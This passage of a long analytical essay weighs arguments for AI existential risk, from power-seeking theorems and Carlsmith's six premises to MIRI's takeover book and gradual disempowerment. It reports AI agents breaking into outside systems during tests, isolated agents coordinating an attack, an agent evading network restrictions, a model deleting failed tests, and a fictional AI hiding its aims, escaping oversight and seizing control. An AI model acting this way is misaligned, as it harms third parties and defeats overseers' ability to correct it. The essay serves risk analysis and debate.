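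Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which matters for Carlsmith's argument mainly if an AI is already trying to disempower people and they want to stop it. He also objects that "power" in this sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could use to save the whales, for example.

He next objects that if the reasoning worked, the problem would be easy to solve. Designers could replace the off switch with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that an agent can never leave. With three ordinary rooms and 997 harmless states, the highest reward would be in Dreamland 99.7% of the time, so most agents would go there. A defender could reply that any clever agent would see that the harmless states are all much the same. But then counting states is also weak evidence about whether an agent would avoid being switched off.

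Thorstad's most important objection is that the number of possible goals is little evidence of which goals an AI will actually have, a point Garfinkel illustrated with aeroplane windows. Thorstad strongly opposes robbing an old lady in the street. Someone could list many other crimes he might commit against her, but a longer list would not make him more likely to commit any of them, because his upbringing did not give him values at random.

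This leaves the theorem with little relevance to real systems, but it weakens Carlsmith's argument much less, because he deliberately avoids relying on models of agents that maximise a mathematical function. His claim about misalignment rests on how developers train AI, which experiments can test.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism and defends part of the thesis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of possible outcomes, or of gambles between outcomes. He proves, for several precise definitions of "larger", that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose a more powerful position as a less powerful one.

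He also proves that this often fails to predict anything, because some kinds of power cannot be ranked. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome will choose the first option. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the second, since that gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Nobody can say which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

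This limitation matters much less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Nearly any goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent was already content or would lose a great deal by trying to get it. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the thesis about a world with many powerful agents, where seizing power is risky and total control is out of reach.

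Bostrom also granted that an agent with rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. Anyone who drops the intelligence explosion therefore needs evidence about the goals that training produces. Tarsney is unsure whether alignment will be difficult, and emphasises that he has not shown that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

### What the explicit probabilities make possible

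Carlsmith easily passes the disclosure test, because he names the assumptions he leaves out and explains what difference they would make if true. He does less well on precedence, because his report came after the criticisms by Adamczewski and Garfinkel, and he tries to answer some of them in it. His statement that his basic reasoning never depended on a sudden takeoff may well be accurate, but it can't be confirmed from the report.

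Because Carlsmith wrote down his premises, other people can check his argument. Thorstad could identify the steps that rely on instrumental convergence and attack those. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches Carlsmith's premises to its own claims, so readers can compare the evidence for each. Critics of Christiano's essays had to reconstruct the premises first.

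Readers can also replace Carlsmith's probabilities with their own. Someone who gives the third premise a probability of 10% instead of his 40% gets a total of about 1.3%. Carlsmith himself tried low and high values for all the premises, and the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying the probabilities therefore doesn't settle how large the risk is, but it does show where people disagree.

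A long chain of premises can also mislead. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall probability. They may also forget to assume the earlier premises are true when judging a later one. To check for these problems, Carlsmith repeated the exercise with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits the check is weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also mentions that his friends and colleagues are unusually worried about AI, which may have influenced all of his figures.

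The motte-and-bailey charge is weak against Carlsmith. Betz interpreted Bostrom as saying that catastrophe is the default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith dropped the explosion from his argument and estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe within half a century, which he later raised to more than 10%. He calls this risk "disturbingly substantive" and leaves open what people should do about it. Anyone who cites his report to support a much higher probability or a particular drastic policy needs further argument.

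### The incidents of 2026

Carlsmith also described events that he called warning shots. He wrote that if early, strategically aware agents tried to lie to people, break out of contained environments, gain unauthorised access to resources or interfere with their own rewards, this would be an important sign that training methods were inadequate.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the largest incident, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages and joined the same attack. Independent investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Both companies paused some of their training or testing. Another agent later got past network restrictions during training at OpenAI. OpenAI also shelved the release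 of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

These incidents are strong evidence for much of Carlsmith's first premise. The agents were skilled at hacking, which Carlsmith lists among the abilities that bring power, and they planned over many steps. They also understood that access to other people's computers would help them. Companies also continue to invest heavily in such agents, which supports the second premise.

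The evidence for the third premise is more mixed. Two leading developers with large safety teams failed to keep their agents within bounds, even though the agents could presumably explain at least as well as GPT-4o why breaking into another organisation's systems is wrong. This makes Thorstad's experiment with the cancer question look less reassuring. But the developers had set the agents hacking tasks and misconfigured some of the tests, so agents may have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. The shelved model also supports one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubt, that visible misbehaviour makes a system unattractive to deploy.

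The fourth premise requires systems in use to cause more than $1 trillion in damage, and the 2026 incidents caused far less. They show goal pursuit in Thorstad's sense, because the agents sought access that nobody had given them in order to do well on a task, but they do not show catastrophic goal pursuit. An agent trying to find out how a test is scored has limited use for power, and nothing in these events suggests that it would have gone on to seek control over people.

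The attacks leave the fifth premise, that such failures could grow into permanent disempowerment, as uncertain as before. People noticed the attacks and stopped them, as Carlsmith expected for early failures. But in the largest incident, the organisation under attack disclosed the attack before the developer had traced it to its own agents, and further trouble followed the first pauses. The sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is a value judgement that no security incident could confirm.

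Someone who used Carlsmith's original figures might now treat the first two premises as certain and raise the third from 40% to 60%, which would bring the overall probability to 14.8%. If they also thought the developers' response was a good sign and lowered the fifth premise from 40% to 25%, the overall probability would fall to 9.3%. If they instead thought the pauses had achieved nothing and raised the fifth premise to 60%, it would be 22%.

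Evidence from the next few years may be harder to interpret. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to misbehave less often where people can see it, whether or not their goals are better. A decline in reported incidents could therefore mean that developers have solved the problem or that the systems have learned to hide it. Researchers could help separate these explanations by deciding beforehand what results they would expect under each, for instance in tests that the systems cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

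## Yudkowsky and Soares from the intelligence explosion to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Carlsmith left the intelligence explosion out of his argument and arrived at a fairly low probability of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also say their case does not need one, but they are almost certain of disaster. The title of their September 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its conclusion about superintelligent AI. The book barely mentions the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky had treated in 2013 as one of four main theses behind his concern. He and Soares are the clearest candidates for having dropped the old argument's main premise while keeping its urgency, so theirs is the hardest case for people who defend the change.

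### Speed in MIRI's texts, 2008 to 2025

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought it likely that one AI would pull far ahead of everything around it within weeks or hours, then quickly produce technologies that people would need decades to develop. Hanson thought that humanity's power lies largely in its shared culture, which a single clever machine could not easily surpass. He still expected dramatic change, and in one of his models machines speed up the whole economy until it doubles every few months.

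Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvested interest. At 10% a year, a $1 bond grows to $6 after fifty years if its owner sets the interest aside, and to about $148 if the owner continuously reinvests it. People have improved their tools and institutions, he argued, but the brain that does the improving has hardly changed in ten thousand years. An AI that rewrote its own way of thinking would increase its ability to make further improvements, much as reinvested interest earns more interest. He expected such a process either to peter out or to go extremely fast, because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce anything in between.

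Yudkowsky called his 2013 report on the intelligence explosion the "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to that debate. In it he describes three possible outcomes, which depend on how much an AI gains by investing its work in its own improvement:

- *Fizzle.* An AI that invests an amount of work *w* gains only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, it gains about 6.9, and reinvesting that gain adds less than 0.01.
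- *Combustion.* AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking, and growth accelerates smoothly. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson and says that it gives people "some chance to react".
- *Explosion.* One AI improves its software or gets hold of much more hardware, and gains so much that it can quickly do the same again.

In Yudkowsky's 2013 argument, the explosion would take away people's chance to react, but he did not present extinction as certain. He thought it should be possible, though difficult, to build an AI with good and stable preferences. He associated large gains from self-improvement with a wider range of outcomes, depending on what people did. He became nearly certain of extinction later, while the explosion was becoming less important to his argument.

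According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had taken over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson. By 2021 Yudkowsky was telling Christiano that even a slow takeoff would end with everyone dead. In 2022 Soares described the *sharp left turn*. He expected an AI's abilities to start carrying over to many new fields, while the training that had made it behave well failed to carry over. This would be a sudden change in one system and would not require a feedback loop.

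In *The Problem* (2025), an introductory essay that Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, MIRI still expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. A feedback loop is one of several reasons. Others are that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. Even without a feedback loop, MIRI argues, AI tends to overtake people soon after it can do a task at all. In Go, it went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI pictures superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people and so do about 200 years of research in a week.

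By 2025, MIRI's argument had therefore stopped depending on self-improvement, but in this essay it still depended on speed. Readers challenged the evidence, noting that chess programs took about forty years to go from human level to far beyond it, and Go programs about eight. A defender of the essay accepted these figures and agreed that the passage exaggerated, but thought the basic point was sound because people do not compete for long once a machine can do their particular job. One of the essay's editors was about 70% confident that most of its points also hold in a slow takeoff, but said the editing had not checked for this.

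### Collier's review

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (2025). She is worried about superintelligent AI herself and thinks future systems have a real chance of taking over the world. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a fast takeoff, a rapid and sharp rise from below human ability to above it in most intellectual tasks, but give it only two sentences in their introduction. She points out that AI progress has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has now been in that range for years.

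Collier finds the hidden premise in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". She argues that they can rule out trial and error only by assuming that today's systems are too different from superintelligence for anyone to learn from them. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast.

Collier also suspects that the conclusion came before the reasons. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand and, by her account, argued that its values would change suddenly as it improved itself. In the book, he and Soares argue that developers cannot control an AI's values because they grow it through training instead of designing it. She reasons that if both methods lead to the same disaster, neither can be the real source of the danger.

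### Harms's reply

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Both he and Yudkowsky think that an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely. But Harms says that catastrophe would be the likeliest outcome even if AI improved relatively slowly, and that the book helped him see this. He goes through a summary of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, and asks whether each claim needs an explosion:

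| Claim in the book | Harms's answer | What slower progress could change |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible and will eventually exist | Independent of speed | Only the date |
| Developers cannot reliably give AI human values | Independent, though people might learn how in time | They have longer to learn |
| Training gives AIs goals of their own | Independent of speed | Researchers can study those goals in weaker systems |
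| Nearly any AI will want power | Independent of speed | Rivals may make seizing power too risky |
| Humanity gets only one chance | Does not need an explosion, as he argues at length | Earlier failures may teach people more |
| Extinction is nearly certain | Does not need an explosion, but he gives no separate argument | Every extra safeguard has more time to work |
| Only a global halt makes sense | The same | Other policies may become competitive |
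| Governments should at least prepare to pause | The same | Very little |

Harms is right about most of the individual claims. But extinction is nearly certain only if the claims together imply that everything people try in the extra time will fail. Showing that each claim *could* be true when progress is slow doesn't establish this.

He also corrects Collier on whether the danger has to come from a single AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman machines waiting for the right day to act. The 2013 report had already considered a feedback loop running through a worldwide population of AIs, so this was not a late addition.

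Harms does not remember sudden change during self-improvement ever being the main problem in the older argument about values. He recalls that the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or specify a process that would find them. The 2013 report partly supports both Harms and Collier. In it, Yudkowsky listed two design problems: keeping a self-improving AI's preferences stable and giving it human values. Only the first comes from self-improvement, so Yudkowsky could drop that part of the argument and keep the other.

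Yudkowsky has been open about a different change. His old argument was that leaving out a small part of human values would ruin the future. Harms reports him as saying that the book puts little emphasis on this argument because current methods are too crude to capture all but a small part of those values.

### The takeover scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters to a fictional takeover. A company gives a new model an enormous amount of computing power and leaves it to work on hard problems overnight. The model forms aims that its makers did not intend, hides them, escapes and eventually gains control of the planet. It becomes vastly more intelligent only afterwards. According to Harms, the authors arranged the story this way to show that a takeover doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

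Collier replied in the comments under his essay that the story still contains a radical discontinuity. One night an AI gains a new ability and a new desire to escape, and it takes over the world within months. She pointed out that the AI deliberately improves itself during training, which no earlier model in the story could do, and starts to think in a way its overseers cannot read.

Another reader thought she had exaggerated the break. In the story, earlier models had similar thoughts but could not act on them, and human engineers made the technical advances behind the new one. He compared those advances to the changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when OpenAI's models learned to use tools and to reason at length before answering. He expected real progress to be somewhat smoother than in the story, but did not think the story relied on magic technology.

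A third commenter suggested that the plot would work without the jump. An update might change how an AI expresses its thoughts without making it any cleverer, and that alone could defeat the tools that monitor it. For example, if a model learned sarcasm, an overseer that couldn't recognise sarcasm might take its words literally.

The scenario therefore contains no intelligence explosion before the takeover, as Harms says, but one system's abilities do change abruptly. The proposed repair would make oversight fail more gradually, but it would not explain why the company had learned too little from earlier models to contain this one. A story can show that disaster is possible without an explosion, but the book's title is a claim that disaster would follow however events unfolded.

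### Whether gradual progress gives more than one try

Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but everyone dies if they fail. There is only one try because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible, whether or not the problem resembles earlier ones. Harms agrees that studying weaker AIs is useful, and that even one that tries to take over and fails might teach people something, but he regards this as practice on an easier task.

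The analogy counters Collier's claim that the one-shot argument depends on present research being useless. It also weakens the book's conclusion, because if earlier work can prepare people for their only attempt, that attempt may succeed. Many satellites work on their first launch, although engineers can only test them on the ground beforehand.

Christiano had already complained that Yudkowsky confuses the claim that people have to align AI correctly on the first "critical" try with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second, and the philosopher Will MacAskill quotes him approvingly in his review of the book. Confusing these two claims is closer to a motte-and-bailey than anything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the intelligence explosion. The first claim is easy to defend, but the case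 for near-certain failure requires something close to the second, which is much harder to show.

MIRI combines the claims in one sentence of its essay. It expects people to need several solutions that all work on the decisive attempt, despite having had "little time to iterate" and no practice on less capable AI. The claim about time depends on fast progress, while the claim about practice depends on the problems not showing up in weaker systems, which could be true at any speed but needs evidence.

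MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period. He expects the step from AI that can automate AI research to true superintelligence to take months or years. During that time, people would align systems slightly below human level, use them to help align slightly better ones, and so on. He thinks the question is whether each generation can align the next, rather than whether people could align a superintelligence by themselves.

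One critic of MIRI's essay made a rough estimate of how much such AIs could help. If a company had AIs as good as the best human experts and used a fifth of their work for safety, the critic estimated, within two months they would do the equivalent of about eight years' work by 10,000 top researchers. The critic assumed that the AIs would sincerely try to do the work well. One of the essay's editors replied that this assumption takes for granted much of what is in dispute, and doubted that AI would speed up safety research as much as it speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

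#### Dragons

The most detailed exchange was between Yudkowsky and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a city that raises a dragon. The keepers can safely learn from their mistakes while the dragon is small, but once it is strong enough to burn down the city, they must depend on what they learned when it was weaker. He said it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, or whether the city has a hundred dragons.

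He illustrated the problem with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the stage when people can survive a failure and the stage when they can't. People notice early signs of twelve of these changes, and imagine and test for another six, but the last six surprise them. Two-thirds of their solutions keep working anyway, but a third fail, and everyone dies.

A reader objected that two-thirds might be plenty. That depends on whether people need every safeguard to work or only one. Suppose there are three safeguards that fail independently, each with a two-thirds chance of working. If all three must work, people survive about 30% of the time. If any one is enough, they survive about 96% of the time. An AI clever enough to understand all the safeguards might defeat them together, which would lower that chance. Yudkowsky's example therefore needs a further argument about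 how safeguards fail.

Shlegeris agreed that no amount of testing removes all the risk. But Yudkowsky was claiming that the lessons would *probably* fail to carry over, and the difference between small and large dragons does not establish that. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. Shlegeris thought the outcome depends on two levels of ability, the one at which AIs begin to want to take over and the one at which they could succeed:

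- If AIs begin to want power long before they can take it, researchers can study the problem in weak systems and try out remedies.
- If they begin to want it only when they are already far better than people at everything, there will be a period in which very capable AIs can help with safety.
- If both happen at about the same level, there is little opportunity for either.

Rapid progress makes the dangerous case more likely, because even quite different levels of ability would then arrive close together. Yudkowsky had granted gradual progress for the sake of argument, so he needed another reason to expect the levels to coincide. He answered that many other things would also change, and that present techniques were already failing on small problems. He mentioned an AI model that deleted tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code.

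Another participant offered a better reason to distrust the earlier evidence. Unlike a satellite, a superintelligent AI would know whether it was being tested or had a real chance to take over. The participant compared this to a satellite with separate code for testing and launch, whose engineers are allowed to run only the test code. Researchers could try to build tests that an AI cannot tell from reality, but the participant doubted this would work on a superintelligence. Shlegeris's side replied that researchers could start with weaker AIs, which are easier to fool.

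#### No single decisive system

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics at Mechanize, rejected the idea that there will be a single "it" to build. In the discussion of Harms's essay, he compared AI to a population of genetically engineered people who become a little more capable every year. They would gradually take on more jobs, wealth and political power, and there would be no one generation that parents had to get right. He expects developers to keep releasing imperfect AI systems and correcting them, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot, Sydney, became hostile to users.

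A commenter replied that people might lose the ability to change course long before any AI took over, and that nothing would warn them when it happened. If there is no clear moment of failure, people may not know when they have to stop. Barnett's picture weakens the claim that everything depends on one attempt, but he still has to explain why people would keep correcting AI systems after handing them most of the power.

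Carlsmith, who has also written about first critical tries, thinks that people could plausibly avoid ever giving a single AI the ability to take over, and that they should try to. He finds it harder to see how they could keep AIs from having that ability collectively while using them throughout the economy. A slow transition therefore weakens the one-shot claim much more for a single system than for all AI systems together.

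### "Risk is high" and "everyone dies"

Collier and Harms agreed on more than their essays suggest. Collier wrote that she would accept the claim that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She thought MIRI's case was "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity, but saw no argument that made doom certain. She said that taking over the world is very hard and may require experiments and physical work that even a brilliant machine cannot speed up. AIs might outperform human experts for a long time without being able to take over, and what happened in that period would depend partly on how people responded.

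Harms agreed that the book fails to show that disaster is certain. He also rejected a defence that other supporters might offer, that the authors only mean people will die if they build superintelligence with *today's* methods. He called this a "motte argument" and said that what matters is how good the methods will be when somebody builds it. Another commenter read the authors as saying that the outcome is obvious unless people learn something surprising, which is weaker than claiming to have proof but much stronger than what Collier accepts.

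MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In the discussion of the essay, a critic guessed that having three years with roughly human-level AI before anything much stronger existed would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. By that guess, someone who puts the risk at 95% without those three years would put it at about 32% with them. If they think the two cases are equally likely, their overall risk is about 63%. To reach 90% overall, they would have to put the risk with the three years at 80% or more, even if they thought disaster was certain without them.

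MIRI has a reason for such a high figure that does not depend on a jump. It thinks learning to align superintelligence could take several generations of researchers, in which case three extra years would hardly matter. One of the essay's editors added that the hopes for using those years well would probably all fail together. If MIRI is right about the difficulty, its near-certainty holds even if takeoff is slow. But the argument then depends almost entirely on how difficult alignment is, and other specialists disagree widely about that. Shlegeris puts the chance of AI takeover at about 35%.

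A 35% risk is still extremely high, and his argument doesn't require a discontinuity. Without a discontinuity, it is therefore much easier to defend the claim that the risk is high than the claim that everyone dies.

The choice of policy depends on this difference too. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt large-scale AI development and to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most powerful 2024 chips without international monitoring. Collier thinks such proposals follow from particular beliefs, including that there will be a single AI that no other system could counter. If doom is not certain, she says, people have to weigh the risks of stopping against those of continuing. The MIRI editor, by contrast, wanted a moratorium because nobody knows what will happen, and saw it as the policy that solves the most problems under that uncertainty. That is a respectable argument for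 a drastic response, but anyone making it has to account for the harms of a halt, which would hardly matter if extinction were nearly certain.

### The tests applied to the authors

Yudkowsky has said publicly that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. He has not abandoned the intelligence explosion, so he had no change of mind about it to announce, but he now relies on it less. In 2013 he used it to explain why people would be unable to restrain AI. MIRI's 2025 essay does not say that other premises now have to explain this.

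Shlegeris made a related complaint about the essay. Someone who expects an invasion of the United States but doesn't know on which coast might recommend a larger army either way, but if they describe only an East Coast invasion, other people can't properly judge their reasons. The editor answered that the intended readers had no view about takeoff speeds, and that explaining the distinction would waste their time. This leaves those readers unable to see which steps are most in dispute, though it may be a sensible choice for an introduction.

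Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a slow takeoff would end in disaster, so he did not invent this position to answer reviews of the book. But Hanson had already attacked foom in 2008, and the fuller argument about dragons came only in 2025, after critics had pressed Yudkowsky on gradual progress.

His record of predictions is mixed. AI did not move through the human range of ability as quickly as he had expected. But Shlegeris credits him and many others with predicting, years in advance, that AIs would learn to cheat on the measures developers use to train them. That supports the claim that training produces unintended goals, but it provides little evidence about whether those goals will lead to extinction, and even less about how fast AI will advance.

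MIRI's essay still presents the feedback loop as a danger that people underestimate. MIRI says this openly alongside its other arguments, so it is not bringing back a claim it had told critics it no longer held. The charge of motte-and-bailey is therefore weak when applied to the intelligence explosion. It is much stronger against anyone who defends the book by saying that people will have only one decisive try, or that today's methods are inadequate, and then goes back to saying that everyone will die.

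### The tests applied to Collier

Collier changed her argument as well. Harms quotes an earlier version of her review, and its wording differs from the one that Collier now has online:

| Subject | Wording that Harms quotes | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the authors fail to justify | "an intelligence explosion" | "fast takeoff" |
| Its place in MIRI's thinking | "a key plank of the MIRI story" | "a key plank of previous iterations of the MIRI story" |
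| What today's AI differs from | "the thing on the other side of FOOM" | "the superintelligence we'll have to deal with" |
| What depends on it | "everything that follows" | The certainty of doom and the failure of every attempt to prevent it |

Commenting on Harms's essay, she explained that her drafts had tried to distinguish foom, an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a discontinuity. She had then chosen the most extreme formulation, which she now agreed was "not accurate". She disclosed this clearly, but not in the review itself. The review's current text mentions an earlier version only in saying that Yudkowsky disagreed with it, and does not list what she changed.

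She changed her account of which premise the book's argument needs, but her verdict on the book stayed the same. That would be suspicious if she had simply looked for another objection, but her revised charge is narrower, and the overnight change in the book's scenario gives it some support. Her objection to the authors' certainty also never depended on the word "explosion".

One part of the revision is incomplete. She still writes that roughly the first two-thirds of the book is the older MIRI story, in which the intelligence explosion is essential. This does not fit Harms's account, in which the explosion comes only after the takeover. She also still writes that having more than one shot "follows" from continuous progress, although in the comments she claimed only that gradual progress gives people a good argument that they *might* be fine.

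## Gradual disempowerment, an argument without a takeover

Collier and Harms disagreed about how suddenly AI might take over, but another argument for AI risk involves no takeover. In this scenario, people lose control of the future because institutions stop depending on them, even if AI systems don't deceive anyone or want power.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave this argument its best-known form in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and contrasted it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. Their argument resembles Christiano's "going out with a whimper", but Christiano blamed systems that pursue badly chosen measures. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each AI does roughly what its developer wants.

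### How institutions might stop serving people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
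4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. When one system drifts away from human interests, it pulls the others with it.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence events, and cannot regain the ability to do so.

Governments and cultures have always depended on human labour, which makes the dependence easy to overlook. A government that ruins its population loses taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A way of life that leaves its followers unable to work tends to die out with them. If AI does the work, the government can keep its revenue and the harmful culture can keep spreading.

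The fifth step is supposed to explain why people would not simply use one system to repair another. Workers who lose their wages might ask the state to protect them, but the companies that replaced them would have more money to spend on lobbying and on persuading the public that automation is good. The laws those companies won would make them even richer.

Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future government funded by taxes on AI to governments funded by oil, which therefore need little from their citizens' labour. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries with extensive public services, though their citizens have little say in government. The comparison is therefore better evidence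 that people will lose influence than that they will lose their livelihoods.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

A year earlier, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had described a different gradual route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls the conventional picture the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal, kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. In her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society's ability to recover from shocks, until one shock causes an irreversible collapse.

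She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads along connections and grows through feedback, as when a failed power station overloads its neighbours and brings down a grid. Society may partly recover several times while becoming more fragile. Beyond some threshold, a modest disturbance can change the whole system abruptly.

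Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and constant surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, and these existing problems make it much more destructive. Already unstable markets collapse, riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

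This scenario of accumulating harms ends in wreckage, whereas the civilisation that Kulveit and colleagues describe might be more productive than ever but not run for people's benefit. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes both as "gradual loss of control". But accumulating harms produce visible accidents that might provoke a response, while disempowerment could proceed during an economic boom.

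Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors might rebuild over centuries, and her scenario gives no reason why they couldn't.

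### What the steps require

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires very capable AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. As long as such teams perform better than AI alone, employers and governments still need some people. The third step takes full effect only when human help adds almost nothing in almost any job. Kasirzadeh's scenario can work with less capable systems, because it mostly extends harms that already exist, such as fraud, surveillance and job losses.

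Neither argument needs foom or a discontinuity. But Kasirzadeh's scenario assumes that change outpaces adaptation, because in it AI spreads too quickly for workers to move into other jobs. The competition Kulveit and colleagues describe could work slowly, with firms that keep human staff falling slightly further behind their competitors each year. A slow process gives people more time to notice and resist it, so the argument's proponents have to show that this resistance would fail.

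The argument must also show that people could not recover their influence later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) models human agency on a scale from 0, for no meaningful influence over civilisation, to 1, for strong influence. A low score describes human influence at one moment, but permanent disempowerment also requires that people have lost every realistic means of restoring it. People delegate decisions all the time without losing control, because they can still change the rules or take back the authority.

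Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose their leverage. Even under a dictator, people have some power if they can strike, refuse to pay taxes or disobey orders as soldiers, but once nobody needs them, they can only ask for what they want. This is a serious reason to expect recovery to be hard, but it applies only after AI has replaced people in the economy and the security forces.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would fight long before then. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that both papers include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the people whose jobs are now at risk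 are often highly skilled and may be better at organising.

The machine-breakers are a mixed precedent, since he concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. Strikes have worked better, but they depend on employers needing the strikers. His evidence therefore suggests that early resistance is likely, but it doesn't show that late resistance would succeed.

His other point is harder to answer. He expects the outcome to vary between the European Union, China and the United States because they regulate AI in very different ways, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a global and permanent loss. If one large region kept people in charge, humanity could still recover. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that such a region would fall behind economically and militarily, but then their conclusion depends on how much advantage a country gains by removing people from decisions.

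Jedlička proposes the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by people anticipating very powerful AI. His account reintroduces a discontinuity, but in politics rather than in the AI itself.

### Owners, voters and their AI advisers

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that a researcher posted in 2025 after spending a couple of days with the paper. He agrees that people may lose their wages but points out that they will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to their owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs should push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Owners could also have superhuman AI invest for them.

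Kulveit answered in the comments that property rights exist only because states enforce them, so people who live on investments depend on the state more than workers do. One of his co-authors added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. The co-author also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Another commenter pointed out that such investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules therefore help explain why wealth might pass to a few well-placed investors, but not why it would pass to AI.

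The critic expects people with money to keep control of culture too, because producers have to supply what those people want. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want. His example was anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but still influence what Elon Musk thinks. The critic answered that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. But ownership may not help much if each owner tells the AI to attract as many clicks as possible.

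They disagree most about politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that defends a scheme for organising AI agents into corporations, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But these are formal powers, and people could keep them after they stop having any practical effect. Kulveit's example was the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the name of a king who has no say in how it is spent. Kulveit expects AI systems that work for a government to serve the institution, while the people nominally in charge only approve its decisions.

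A reader objected that British kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and the crown gave up its remaining powers peacefully only after further revolutions abroad. The reader thought AI could take power in a similar way, violently in a few countries and by surrender elsewhere. If so, the example supports the older takeover argument better than it supports gradual disempowerment.

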